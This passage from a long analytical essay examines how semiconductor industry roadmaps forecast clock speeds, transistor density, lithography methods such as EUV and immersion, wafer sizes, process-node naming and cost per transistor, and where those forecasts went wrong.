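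An outside researcher who noticed this gap asked a number of industry insiders whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown or the industry had held on to ambitious targets until it had to admit defeat. Most of those who replied explained the physics of the breakdown but did not address the question. Robert Dennard did, though he declined to judge between "wishful thinking" and hard facts. He wrote that predicting the future is difficult and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

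Dennard's answer is more useful than it may look. Experts had often predicted the end of a chip trend, and engineers had usually found a way around the obstacle. A working group member who proposed in 2001 that clock speeds would be flat after 2004 would have had sound physical reasons, but the industry's track record would have been evidence against the proposal. Extrapolating was the safer bet in any given year, though it was certain to fail when the trend stopped.

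### Were the figures only targets?

Defenders of the clock row usually say it was a target, not a promise. This has some merit, since the 2001 edition included a warning about its red numbers. Its foreword also predicted that better transistors alone would struggle to maintain the historical rate of improvement, and called for innovation in circuit and system design as well.

The defense explains why the number for 2016 was so high, but it accounts less well for the list of reasons. The designers had already lowered their forecast once, when they stopped counting on shorter pipeline stages, so they were willing to revise it for a limit they took seriously. Power was also a limit, but they didn't lower the forecast for it until 2007. The defense also doesn't explain why the 2005 edition kept the steep growth after manufacturers had begun to change course.

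Some readers treated the targets as forecasts, or even as data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the notes to a chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), lists the roadmap's clock figures for 2001 to 2016 as "data", alongside measurements from 1976 to 1999. Markov calls the figures "consensus estimates" and contrasts the 10 GHz predicted for the 45 nm node with the 3 to 4 GHz seen in practice. He says the figures were too optimistic because the forecasters assumed solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them, and overlooked important limits.

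A harsher criticism from within chip engineering is that projecting more than 10 GHz was of little value even in 2000. On this view, it was already clear that the limit would be below 5 GHz, because of voltage restrictions, overestimated transistor currents and signal delay in the chip's wires. That may be too harsh, since Intel's engineers presented a 10 GHz processor core, made on the 90 nm process, at a leading conference on chip circuits in 2003. Single circuits could evidently run that fast, but nobody could cool a whole chip full of them at a reasonable cost.

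On balance, the roadmap's experts foresaw the cause of the stall but not the stall itself. They knew about leakage and calculated that power would be far over the limit. They then left chip designers to close the 25-fold gap, and kept clock-speed projections that assumed the designers would succeed.

### What a careful reader could have worked out

A reader of the 2001 edition could have doubted its clock speed projections using only the formula for dynamic power and the roadmap's own tables.

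The clock, voltage and power targets fit together only if capacitance, C, stays the same for 15 years. Between 2001 and 2016, the clock target rises by a factor of 17, while voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.4 V, which cuts V² to 13 percent of its starting value. Together, these changes raise power by a factor of about 2.3, close to the 2.2-fold rise in allowable power from 130 to 288 watts. In ITRS's model of the processor, however, the chip's area stays constant while the number of cores and the amount of memory double with each generation. A transistor that shrinks by 30 percent has about 0.7 times the capacitance, so twice as many of them have 1.4 times as much in total. Over the five generations from 130 to 22 nm, C grows more than fivefold. To meet the targets, designers had to find at least a fivefold saving in power, before counting any leakage, and the edition itself estimated the gap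 at a factor of 25.

If the estimated gap grew steadily to a factor of 25 in 15 years, it would widen by 24 percent a year, reaching almost a factor of two after three years and 3.6 after six. At that rate, the problem would have been serious by 2004, although the headline date of 2016 made it look distant.

A second check assumes that the voltage target fails. The 2001 edition had just relaxed that target, and chips on sale were not meeting it. Intel's 2 GHz Pentium 4, made on the older 180 nm process, needed about 1.75 V, while the roadmap's figure for 2002 to 2004 was 1.0 V. If voltage had stopped falling at 1.0 V, the clock speed that fit within the planned power would have been the target clock speed multiplied by V², where V is the planned voltage in volts.

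| Year | Clock target (GHz) | Planned voltage (V) | Clock at 1.0 V for the same power (GHz) | Intel desktop chip, highest speed (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The right-hand columns agree more closely than I would expect from such a rough method, which ignores leakage and the growth of C as well as the designers' savings, which work in the opposite direction. The flat shape is more reliable than the individual values. Almost all of the planned growth in clock speed after 2007 depended on cutting the voltage. Even a reader who wrongly assumed the voltage would stop falling at 0.8 V would have calculated 7.2 GHz for 2016, only a quarter of the target.

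So a careful reader in 2001 could have said that clock growth would drop to 17 percent a year at best by about 2005, and that even this required voltages well below 1 V, which leakage was making harder to reach. In 2003 the same reader would have found the gate-length schedule unchanged and the design problem still open. The outcome was uncertain, because the designers might have found their 25-fold saving or a new kind of transistor might have leaked less. But the reader would have known to check voltage in each new edition of the roadmap and each new processor, since the clock could not keep rising for long after voltage stopped falling.

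## Walls the roadmap announced that did not stop density

The roadmap's experts projected growth in clock speed, but it stalled. Nearly the reverse happened with density. The 1999 edition warned that chip makers lacked many of the solutions they would need at the 100 nm node, due in 2005, and that this "Red Brick Wall" could block the scaling predicted by Moore's law. The 2001 ITRS moved the date up to "as early as 2003".

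The wall was still at 100 nm, but the half-pitch schedule now reached 100 nm two years sooner. Kahng's *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks* gives a different estimate, placing the wall for four of the red requirements six to nine years away as of 1999 and four to six years away as of the 2001 edition. By that estimate, the date hardly moved, staying between 2005 and 2008.

Density kept increasing past all these dates. Intel publishes the area of a standard six-transistor memory cell with each new process, and because the circuit stays the same, that area is a convenient measure of density.

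| Start of production | Intel process | Area of one memory cell (square micrometers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 90 nm | 1.00 |
| 2005 | 65 nm | 0.57 |
| 2007 | 45 nm | 0.346 |
| 2009 | 32 nm | 0.171 |
| 2011 | 22 nm | 0.092 |

The cell shrank by a factor of almost 11 in eight years, halving about every 2.3 years.

The process names in the table overstate how early these chips passed 100 nm. According to the 2003 *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, chips advertised as "90 nm" that year had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm. When the committee asked, manufacturers said their number was an average of the half-pitch and the printed gate length. For example, a 115 nm half-pitch and a 65 nm gate average 90 nm. Measured by half-pitch alone, memory chips passed 100 nm around 2004 and Intel's processors only in 2007, with the 45 nm process, and neither slowed down at that point.

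### What the wall was made of

Arden (2003), in *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology*, lists the requirements that made up the wall. Arden worked on the roadmap's subject matter at the German chip maker Infineon. These are some of the rows:

| Requirement | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch (nm) | 130 | 80 | 45 |
| Alignment of one printed layer with the next (nm) | 46 | 28 | 18 |
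| Gate insulator, as an equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide (nm) | 1.3–1.6 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Barrier layer around copper wires (nm) | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Dielectric constant of the insulation between wires | 3.0–3.6 | 2.6–3.1 | 2.1 |

Half-pitch and alignment largely determine how many transistors fit on a chip. The other three rows have more to do with the chip's speed and how much current it wastes. For example, a lower dielectric constant between the wires lets signals travel faster.

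The roadmap's revisions already showed this difference. Kahng notes that between 1999 and 2001 the targets for half-pitch and alignment became more demanding, while those for the gate insulator, the copper barrier and the wire insulation became easier. Arden attributes the delay in wire insulation to severe problems with the new materials. Some of the predicted obstacles therefore did cause delays, but the industry relaxed the requirements for speed and kept packing lines more tightly.

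### The gate insulator

Most of the alarm was about the insulating layer under the gate. A later review of the roadmap's forecasts, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites two articles from 2000 about the wall, and both emphasize leakage through this layer.

The gate controls the transistor by attracting charge through the insulator, as one plate of a capacitor attracts charge to the other. The capacitance per unit area is proportional to κ/t, where κ is the insulator's dielectric constant and t is its thickness. A shorter gate needs more capacitance per unit area to control the silicon below, and with silicon dioxide (κ = 3.9) the only way to get it was to make the insulator thinner.

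Thinning the insulating layer below about 2 nm lets much more current leak through it. Electrons behave partly as waves, and the wave fades out gradually inside the insulator. If the layer is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the far side, so some electrons do too. Because the wave fades exponentially, leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.2 nm removed, or about 10,000-fold between 2.0 and 1.2 nm.

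According to Gargini, Carver Mead of Caltech calculated in 1971 that leakage would become too high for many uses at a thickness of 5 nm. Lower voltages and other workarounds let the industry go well below that thickness. In 1991 Gordon Moore began asking what the industry would do when the workarounds ran out, but by Gargini's account nobody was willing to act.

The minimum thickness of a chip's gate insulator depends on how much leakage the product can tolerate. In Arden's figures for 2005, the limit is 938 amperes per square centimeter of gate for a fast processor but only 0.0022 for a phone chip on standby, about 400,000 times less. The 2001 edition therefore forecast that phone chips would need a new insulating material first, around 2005, although their insulators were thicker.

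The new material works by raising κ instead of lowering t. Engineers compare insulators by their equivalent oxide thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance:

equivalent thickness = t × 3.9/κ

Hafnium dioxide has a κ of roughly 20, so a 5 nm layer of it acts on the transistor like 1 nm of silicon dioxide, but electrons still have to cross 5 nm. This greatly reduces leakage, though by less than the added thickness suggests, because hafnium dioxide is a weaker barrier than silicon dioxide of the same thickness.

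The gates had to change as well as the insulator. At the time, they were made of silicon with added impurities, and a thin zone at the bottom of each gate ran short of charge, which had the same effect as a thicker insulator. The 2001 edition warned that this would cancel the benefit of the new insulator and called for metal gates by about 2007.

In November 2007, Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator and metal gates. The roadmap's experts had correctly predicted the problem, the type of material and the year of the metal gate, but had expected the insulator about two years too early. They were also wrong about the order of products, since high-κ insulators came first in fast processors and spread to phone chips only around 2012. Phone-chip makers probably had an easier alternative, which was to keep a thick insulator and accept slower transistors.

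In the meantime, Intel stopped thinning the insulator. Its 90 nm and 65 nm processes both used about 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide with added nitrogen. To keep improving transistors, Intel stretched or squeezed the silicon crystal so that charge moved through it more easily, a technique called strained silicon that entered production in 2003. The insulator's thickness stalled for four years, but the memory cell shrank by 43 percent in the first two.

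### The double-gate transistor

In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the silicon and has little control over current flowing deeper down. As the source and drain move closer together, more of this current leaks through. One remedy is to put gates on two sides of the silicon. In a FinFET, the silicon is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around it.

In the 2001 edition, the transistor engineers wrote that such designs might enter manufacturing by about 2007, while the factory group expected the change to new kinds of transistor around 2010. Arden thought the less conventional designs needed another 5 to 10 years of engineering from the date of his talk, or until 2007 to 2012. Intel began producing FinFETs in 2011, and the other leading manufacturers followed about three years later.

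The 2007 date was therefore four years too early, and the more cautious estimates were good. But the 2007 date also depended on when manufacturers would need an alternative to flat transistors, which Arden wrote could not go below a gate length of 50 nm without severely sacrificing performance. Manufacturers used strained silicon and the new insulator to take flat transistors to roughly 30 nm, so one solution on the roadmap delayed the need for another.

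The FinFET solved the leakage problem it was meant to solve. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, credits Intel's version with cutting leakage by a factor of ten.

### The lithography nobody had listed

The roadmap did much worse at predicting how manufacturers would print the lines. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a lens, and the smallest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is

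0.25 × λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. In air NA has to be less than 1, and the best lenses reach about 0.93. The most advanced machines of 2001 used 193 nm light, for which the formula gives 52 nm.

The obvious remedy was a shorter wavelength. The 2001 edition treats 157 nm light as the next step, and by the same formula that light would reach 42 nm. The edition lists extreme ultraviolet light and projected electron beams for the 45 nm node and beyond.

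Ordinary lens glass absorbs 157 nm light, so the lenses had to be made from calcium fluoride crystals. The lithographers reported in 2001 that the poor supply and quality of these crystals were already slowing progress. The masks also had to be kept in air almost free of water, and nobody had a good way to protect them from dust. Manufacturers had expected the new machines in 2007, according to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), but Intel dropped them from its plans in May 2003. InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* reports that the machine makers ASML and Nikon, along with other companies, had invested billions in the technology.

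Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, replaced it. Light bends less on entering the wafer's coating from water than from air, so the lens can use a wider cone of light, with an NA of up to 1.35. This lowers the limit for 193 nm light to 36 nm, which is better than 157 nm light achieves in air.

Burn Lin of TSMC promoted immersion lithography in 2002, just after the 2001 edition came out. By the next edition, ITRS's *Lithography* (2003), the working group had added it to the candidates for the 45 nm node, alongside 157 nm light, extreme ultraviolet and three methods using electron beams or no mask. *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004) reports that a symposium of more than 250 people concluded that August that immersion was on course for manufacturing in 2007. Immersion beat seven major contenders, according to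 IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing*. *Intel takes 193nm litho to 15nm* (2009) reports that Intel did not need immersion for its 45 nm chips, which it made with 193 nm light in air, and planned its first immersion machines for the 32 nm process of late 2009.

The 2003 lithography group also placed the 32 nm node "beyond the capabilities of optical lithography". This was correct for a single exposure, since 32 nm is below the 36 nm limit. Manufacturers got around the limit by printing half the lines first and the other half in the gaps between them. Flash memory makers used variations on this method to get below 20 nm by 2013, six years before extreme ultraviolet lithography entered volume production.

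Engineers had underestimated existing light sources before. Spencer and Seidel recall that a SEMATECH workshop in the late 1980s considered using X-rays to print 350 nm lines. In 1994 the industry decided to print them with the ultraviolet lamps it already had. In a 2001 talk summarized in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering recalled that engineers had predicted optical lithography would end at about 1 micrometer. It had since reached a tenth of that size.

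The 2001 edition states that its purpose is to identify barriers and when the industry will reach them, and that its lists of solutions are only examples. The roadmap committee could therefore fairly say that it never tried to predict which solutions would succeed. Still, the lists influenced what people prepared for. The factory planners in the same edition expected 157 nm machines to be among the new equipment they would have to install.

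### Naming a barrier and predicting that it will hold

The engineers of 2001 had the physics right. Silicon dioxide became too leaky, flat transistors lost control of the current, and 193 nm light in air could not print features smaller than around 50 nm. Each of these limits involved one known material or machine, so an engineer could check it with a formula or an experiment. Predicting that density would stop also required knowing that nobody would find a replacement in time, and no formula could show that.

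The experts seem not to have expected scaling to stop. In his 2001 talk, Doering said the consensus was that physical limits alone would allow at least 10 more years of scaling, and perhaps 15. That same year, the committee was moving its "wall" to 2003. These views are consistent only if "wall" meant the point where existing methods would fail, which most readers would not have guessed from the name.

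The warning could have been reasonable even if each engineer was confident about their own problem. If density had depended on five independent solutions, each with a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all five arriving on time would have been only 59 percent. But density did not depend on every red row, and a late solution would usually have caused a delay, not a permanent stall.

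The dates may also have been set early on purpose. Kahng explains that the roadmap's messages to suppliers need some "built-in overshoot", so if the industry needs something in a given year, it asks for it a year sooner to be safe. This padding is useful to suppliers, but it makes the dates misleading as forecasts.

The Red Brick Wall was a false alarm about density, but it looks better as a warning about clock speed. Leakage, the most discussed part of the wall, was also part of the heat problem that stopped clock speeds from rising in about 2004, between the two dates the committee had given. The committee had found a real obstacle and roughly the right year, but it had warned about density, which kept increasing.

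### Forecasts that were too slow

The ordinary targets in the early editions also underestimated density. The 1992 table listed a feature size of 0.10 micrometers (100 nm) for 2007. The 2001 edition listed 65 nm for the same year, and memory makers came close to that. About 2.4 times as many features fit in the same area at 65 nm as at 100 nm.

Other rows of the 1992 table were too optimistic. It projected 16-gigabit memory chips of 1,000 square millimeters for 2007. By 2003 the committee expected 2-gigabit chips of 97 square millimeters for that year, which is only 30 percent more memory per square millimeter. The planners of 1992 had underestimated how fast lines would shrink, but they had also assumed larger chips and more compact memory cells than the industry later made.

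The line-width targets were too slow because the committee kept expecting the industry to return to its older pace. A new node took about three years until the mid-1990s and two years after that, but each edition still forecast three-year steps from the latest node onward.

| Edition | 130 nm due | 100 nm due | 70 nm due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2004 (as 120 nm) | 2007 | not listed |
| 1994 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
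| 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 2001 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |
| 2003 | 2002 (actual) | 2003 | 2006 |

Between 1994 and 2001, the roadmap moved its dates for 100 nm and 70 nm up by four years, but it always placed 70 nm three years after 100 nm. Over a 15-year roadmap, three-year steps raise density only 32-fold, while two-year steps raise it about 180-fold.

By 2003 the committee had good evidence for the faster pace. Memory makers reported reaching 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2000 and 130 nm in 2002. The 2001 edition had dated each of these a year earlier, so the later dates cut the industry's lead over the 1994 schedule to zero at 250 nm, one year at 180 nm and two years at 130 nm. The committee acknowledged that the two-year cycle might continue and promised to revisit the question in 2004, but it kept forecasting a three-year cycle through 2018.

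That forecast was fairly accurate for memory. The 2003 edition listed a DRAM half-pitch of 32 nm for 2013, and the actual figure was about 28 nm. Shrinking from 90 nm in 2004 to that figure took an average of 2.7 years per node. After 2013 the pace slowed much further.

The forecast of slower progress was about a decade early for processors. Intel kept to two-year steps until its 22 nm process of 2011. The 14 nm process took three years, arriving in 2014, and the 10 nm process did not reach volume production until 2019. Someone who believed the 1999 edition would have expected a slowdown for 12 years before it came, and would have had no particular reason to pick 2011. A forecast repeated in every edition gives little information about timing, even if it eventually comes true.

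### Gargini's two lessons

Etiemble quotes two lessons that Gargini drew from this history. The first is that "Predictors of Engineering Limits have Always been Proven Wrong by The Right Improvements", and the second is that "It Would be Wrong to Believe that the Right Fundamental Limits Don't Exist".

The record on density offers plenty of support for the optimistic lesson. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* lists barriers that technical papers announced over more than two decades, at 1 micrometer, then 100 nm, then 10 nm, and concludes that all the predictions had so far been wrong. Gargini adds that the improvements were often available early. Researchers had proposed strained silicon and FinFETs long before manufacturers needed them. After SEMATECH declined to build prototypes, the Belgian research center IMEC showed that both were practical.

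But predictions of limits have not always been proven wrong. Davari, Dennard and Shahidi's 1995 warning about leakage was right for supply voltage and clock speed. Etiemble counts the move to several cores per chip as another limit defeated by the right improvement, but it would be more accurate to say that the limit on clock speed held and designers improved something else. Whether a prediction counts as wrong often depends on which trend people continue to measure.

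Doering's talk shows why limits are hard to date. As a gate gets shorter, the voltage at which the transistor turns on eventually drops sharply. This happens at about 50 nm with one set of materials and thicknesses, and at about 20 nm with a better set, so an engineer who knows only the first set will predict the end of shrinking too soon. Better materials can only postpone the problem of electrons crossing the insulator, because no material can stop them once it is thin enough.

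Doering also thought that progress might well end when the cost of manufacturing outstripped the benefits. The stalled move to larger silicon wafers, which spread the cost of processing over more chips, is an example. The 2001 edition projected a move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers around 2013, though it described growing such large crystals at a reasonable cost as doubtful. The industry did produce 450 mm test wafers, but equipment makers and their customers could not agree to pay for the machines, and chip makers still use 300 mm wafers.

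The 2001 edition said it was hard to imagine how the industry could afford another 15 years of rising factory costs. Most companies could not, and Etiemble reports that by 2021 only TSMC and Samsung could manufacture the most advanced chips. Density had continued to grow, but mainly for companies that could buy from one of those two.

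## How moved dates and changed measures hid stalls

ITRS's *Lithography* (2005) forecast that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light might come into use at a half-pitch of 45 nm, due in 2010, but more likely at 32 nm, due in 2013. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) used nearly the same wording for later generations, forecasting that EUV might come into use at 32 nm but more likely at 22 nm, due in 2016. The half-pitch schedule was the same in both editions, so a reader who checked only that row would have seen no delay, although the likely date for EUV had slipped three years.

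### Reading a slip table

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the light it was meant to replace. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Paul McLellan, writing for the industry site SemiWiki, describes a chain of about eight mirrors that each reflect 70 percent of the light, which leaves 6 percent (0.7⁸). The light comes from droplets of molten tin hit by a laser. If this source is weak, each exposure takes longer and an expensive machine prints fewer wafers. The 2005 lithographers calculated the cost per good wafer layer by dividing the yearly bill for machines, labor and materials by the number of good layers printed, then adding a share of the mask's cost. The power of the source therefore largely determined whether anyone could afford EUV.

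In the 1990s, according to Nanowerk (2014), the chip industry expected to use EUV lithography at the 65 nm node, in about 2005 or 2006. In 2003, Microprocessor Report described Intel's plan to use it for 32 nm chips in 2009, and perhaps for some 45 nm chips before that. David (2004), in *Intel's EUV Lithography Process Line*, also gave 2009. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* later reported that Intel and Samsung had EUV on their roadmaps for 2018 or 2019.

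| Published | Source of the date | EUV production expected | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Industry expectation | 2005–2006 | About 7 |
| 2001 | ITRS | 2010 | 9 |
| 2003 | Intel | 2009 | 6 |
| 2003 | ITRS | 2010 at the earliest | 7 or more |
| 2004 | Intel | 2009 | 5 |
| 2005 | ITRS | 2013 | 8 |
| 2007 | ITRS | 2016 | 9 |
| 2016 | Intel and Samsung | 2018–2019 | 2–3 |
| 2019 | Volume production begins | | 0 |

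Such a table can be read as a graph with the year of publication on the horizontal axis and the promised year on the vertical axis. If a technology is on schedule, the line is flat because every edition gives the same date. If the promised date slips by a year every year, the line rises steadily and the milestone gets no closer.

The slope of the line is the number of years the promised date moved divided by the number of years between the two publications. From 2001 to 2007, the ITRS date moved six years in six, a slope of 1. Between 2005 and 2007 the slope was 1.5, so the expected wait for EUV was growing. From 2007 to 2016 the date moved only two or three years in nine, a slope of about 0.3, and EUV did arrive. Intel promised the same date in 2003 and 2004, a slope of zero, but that date was ten years too early, so the slope between two promises made a year apart is weak evidence of progress.

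McLellan took a similar series of expected dates for EUV from a talk by Wally Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. In 2003 the expected date was 2009, in 2005 it was 2011, and in 2006 it was 2013. By the time McLellan wrote, it was 2015, "Maybe." His reading of the dates was sound, but he wrongly concluded that EUV would never work economically.

The power of the light source would have been a better guide. ITRS's *Lithography* (2009) ranked it as the most prominent concern about EUV and set a requirement of more than 180 watts. Merritt's *Moore's Law threatened by lithography woes* (2012) reported that experts at a symposium that year said sources had to become nearly 20 times more powerful and hoped to have 200 watts by 2014. That implies machines were then running at little more than 10 watts. When McLellan wrote his article, the best source had reached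 80 watts. The promised date was still moving, but engineers had closed much of the gap. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* also finds a visible trail of progress in journal articles, patents and conference papers. Hans Meiling of ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, remembers repeated delays in the same period: "every year it was always one more year," he said in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*.

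### What the EUV delay did to chips

Chip makers kept their schedules by printing each difficult layer in two or more steps with the older light. The 2005 edition ranked EUV as the most likely lithography option for 32 nm, but the 2007 edition ranked double patterning first. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel fellow gunshy about EUV future*, Intel's Sam Sivakumar was still promising 22 nm chips for 2011 and 15 nm chips for 2013 while the company was keeping alternatives to EUV open. The 22 nm chips arrived on time, but the 15 nm chips, renamed 14 nm, were a year late.

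The industry delayed its choice of lithography method as well as the EUV machine. Neisser and Wurm (2012) noted in *ITRS lithography roadmap* that nobody had yet decided how to print a 22 nm half-pitch. A year later, *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reported that ASML's customers had put off their decision by another six to nine months and were preparing to manufacture with or without EUV. ITRS (2015) still listed EUV for the smallest features alongside a method that would pattern each layer eight times with 193 nm light.

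Because manufacturers had a substitute, the moving EUV date was poor evidence that density was about to stall, but much better evidence that costs would rise. The 2009 lithographers estimated that double patterning roughly doubled the cost of printing a critical layer at a 45 nm half-pitch. The EUV delay may eventually have affected density too, since Intel blamed the long delay of its 10 nm process partly on the number of patterning steps it needed.

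### 450 mm wafers: a date that held until people tried to meet it

In 2001, factory planners set 2013 as the date for moving from 300 mm wafers to 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. Nobody yet knew how to grow such large crystals affordably. The planners chose 2013 because it was 12 years after the previous change of wafer size and gave them three years to learn from a new type of transistor they expected in 2010.

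| Published | Source of the date | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | ITRS | High-volume production | 2013 |
| 2003 | ITRS | Production | 2012 |
| 2008 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC | Pilot line | 2012 |
| 2012 | TSMC | High-volume production | 2018 |
| 2020 | IRDS | Possible future change | No date |

A steady date is good evidence that a target will be met only if someone is spending money to meet it. Until 2008 this table looked far better than the one for EUV, and its date had even been brought forward a year. No delay had appeared yet because hardly anyone had started the expensive part of the work, where the problems would emerge. EUV's dates slipped early because engineers were building the machines and measuring how far they fell short.

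Money for the 450 mm work came later, but it wasn't enough. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid ASML to develop EUV and 450 mm machines. ASML suspended the 450 mm work in 2013, and a consortium of chip makers in Albany, New York, gave up its own effort a few years later.

Chip makers needed EUV more than they needed 450 mm wafers. Without EUV they had to rely on repeated patterning, which became more expensive and difficult with each generation, so EUV became more valuable as it was delayed. They could still make the most advanced chips on 300 mm wafers, and the benefit of larger wafers was shrinking. A lithography machine prints a wafer one patch at a time, so a wafer with 2.25 times the area takes about 2.25 times as long to expose, and exposure gets little cheaper per chip. The ITRS committee had noted in 2001 that lithography would account for more of the total cost as wafers grew. By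 2005 it made up 30 to 40 percent of manufacturing cost, and extra patterning steps would add to that. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) quotes the 2020 edition of the IRDS as suggesting that savings from EUV could further weaken the financial case for 450 mm.

A slip table alone therefore cannot show whether a technology is late or will never reach production. In 2007, EUV had the worse record of the two technologies, but it was the one that reached production.

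### A disk-drive roadmap that assumed a recovery

Hard-disk makers had a similar problem. Density, the number of bits stored per square inch of disk, had grown by around 40 percent a year for much of the 2000s but slowed sharply after 2010. In 2014 the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium (ASTC), a research group formed by disk-drive companies and their suppliers, published a roadmap in which density rose from a little under 1 terabit per square inch to 10 terabits in 2025, which required growth of about 25 percent a year.

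The recovery depended on heat-assisted recording, in which a laser briefly warms a spot on the disk so that the drive can write a smaller magnetic bit that stays stable once the spot cools. The consortium expected it in 2017. Seagate, the company most committed to the method, announced that year that it would start producing these drives for customers by the end of 2018, but large-scale shipments began only in 2024. In 2025 its densest drives stored roughly 2 terabits per square inch, a fifth of the target, and density had grown by 7 or 8 percent a year since 2014.

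The ASTC planners had a sound physical reason to expect heat-assisted recording to work, and it did. But they projected a return to fast growth as soon as the new method was due, which made the slowdown already visible in shipping products look temporary. The technology arrived late and improved slowly at first, so a table tracking delays to its launch date would have shown only part of the error.

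### How node names left the ruler behind

Changing the unit can hide a slowdown even when every date is met. According to the IRDS account that Frazzoli summarizes, node names moved away from half-pitch in stages. Companies began to average half-pitch with gate length, and then some used gate length alone. Eventually, each new name was 70 percent of the previous one, which produces the same series (22, 15, 10, 7, 5) regardless of what factories achieve.

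According to the IRDS, the most advanced logic chips of 2020, sold as "5 nm", had a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm. Half of that is 18 nm, so by the old definition they belonged to the 18 nm node.

The old roadmap editions show roughly how much slowing the process names concealed. The 2007 ITRS scheduled a 40 nm half-pitch for processors in 2011. Intel's new process that year had exactly that half-pitch, but Intel called it 22 nm, a size the roadmap did not expect until about 2016. The same edition scheduled an 18 nm half-pitch for 2018, so according to the IRDS figure, the industry was two years late by 2020.

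| From 2011 to 2020 | Start | End | Halvings of area | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the names | 22 nm | 5 nm | About 4 | 2.1 |
| Half-pitch, on the IRDS figure | 40 nm | 18 nm | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Half-pitch in the 2007 schedule | 40 nm (2011) | 18 nm (2018) | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The size of the slowdown depends on whose measurement is right. Outside analysts put the tightest half-pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process at about 15 nm. If that figure is right, area halved every 3.2 years and the industry was close to its 2007 schedule. By either measurement, though, the numbers in the process names shrank considerably faster than the lines on the chips.

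### When a new label is fair

Moore's original projection was about the number of components on a chip, and reducing line width was only one way to increase it. A label that no longer corresponds to line width could still be a fair guide to progress. "Equivalent scaling", a term in the 2001 ITRS, meant using new materials to give transistors the electrical improvement that shrinking used to give, even as ordinary shrinking approached its limits. Strained silicon, for example, lets a transistor carry more current without becoming smaller.

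Transistor density provides a good argument for relabeling, because the names of Intel's 45 nm and 10 nm processes understate the improvement between them. By Intel's own count, the 45 nm process of 2007 fitted about 3.3 million transistors into a square millimeter, and the 10 nm process, which reached volume production in 2019, fitted about 100 million, a 30-fold gain. The names imply a gain of (45/10)², or about 20, and the shrinking half-pitch explains about the same amount. Designers achieved the rest by making standard circuit blocks shorter and placing electrical contacts directly above the gates.

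When TSMC moved from 20 nm to 16 nm, it introduced FinFETs but kept the metal pitch of the older process, so density hardly rose. Customers got faster transistors that leaked less, but a buyer who took the new number to mean more transistors per square millimeter would have been wrong. A claim of equivalence therefore has to specify what is equivalent. Speed gained from a new material is no substitute for density if the customer needs more memory on a chip. Similarly, an AI chip maker that quotes speed at a lower numerical precision has not necessarily made a chip that is faster for other work.

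A misleading label can also cause a false alarm. The IRDS objected that companies were already announcing technologies "below 1 nm", which made the end of shrinking look closer than it was. Someone who took the names literally would have expected transistors to run out of atoms, but the lines on real chips were still many times wider than the names implied.

Even Intel's favorable count contains a slowdown that its process names did not show. A 30-fold gain in 12 years means doubling about every 2.4 years, while doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold gain. Most of the lost time came between the 14 nm process of 2014 and the 10 nm process of 2019. The delay was visible in Intel's dates but not in the names, where going from 14 to 10 looked like a normal step.

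### The cost row was an assumption

The economic reason for shrinking transistors was to make each one cheaper. The 2001 ITRS lists an "affordable" cost per transistor that falls by 29 percent a year from 2001 to 2016. This rate follows if the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years while the chip's price stays flat. The cost per transistor then halves in two years, so each year it falls to 0.71 (the square root of one half) of the previous year's cost. Historically, the number of transistors on a chip had quadrupled every three years while the chip's cost rose by a factor of 1.4. The cost per transistor therefore fell to 0.35 (1.4/4) of its starting value in three years, which is almost the same annual rate.

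The committee started from past selling prices, subtracted an assumed profit margin of 60 percent for processors, and extended the result at the historical rate. According to the edition's glossary, it worked out these figures independently of chip size and density. They showed what customers would need to pay for the market to keep growing, and the committee did not calculate them from the cost of running a factory.

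Meanwhile, the design engineers had changed their part of the forecast after finding that logic circuits were now shrinking only as fast as lithography allowed. The roadmap scheduled a new node only every three years, so the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size would double every three years, while the cost of each transistor was still supposed to halve every two. Multiplying the number of transistors by the cost of each gives the cost of a finished chip implied by the roadmap.

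| Year | Transistors on a standard processor (millions) | Affordable cost per transistor (millionths of a cent) | Implied cost of the packaged chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 97 | 107 | $104 |
| 2004 | 193 | 38 | $73 |
| 2007 | 386 | 13.3 | $51 |
| 2010 | 773 | 4.71 | $36 |
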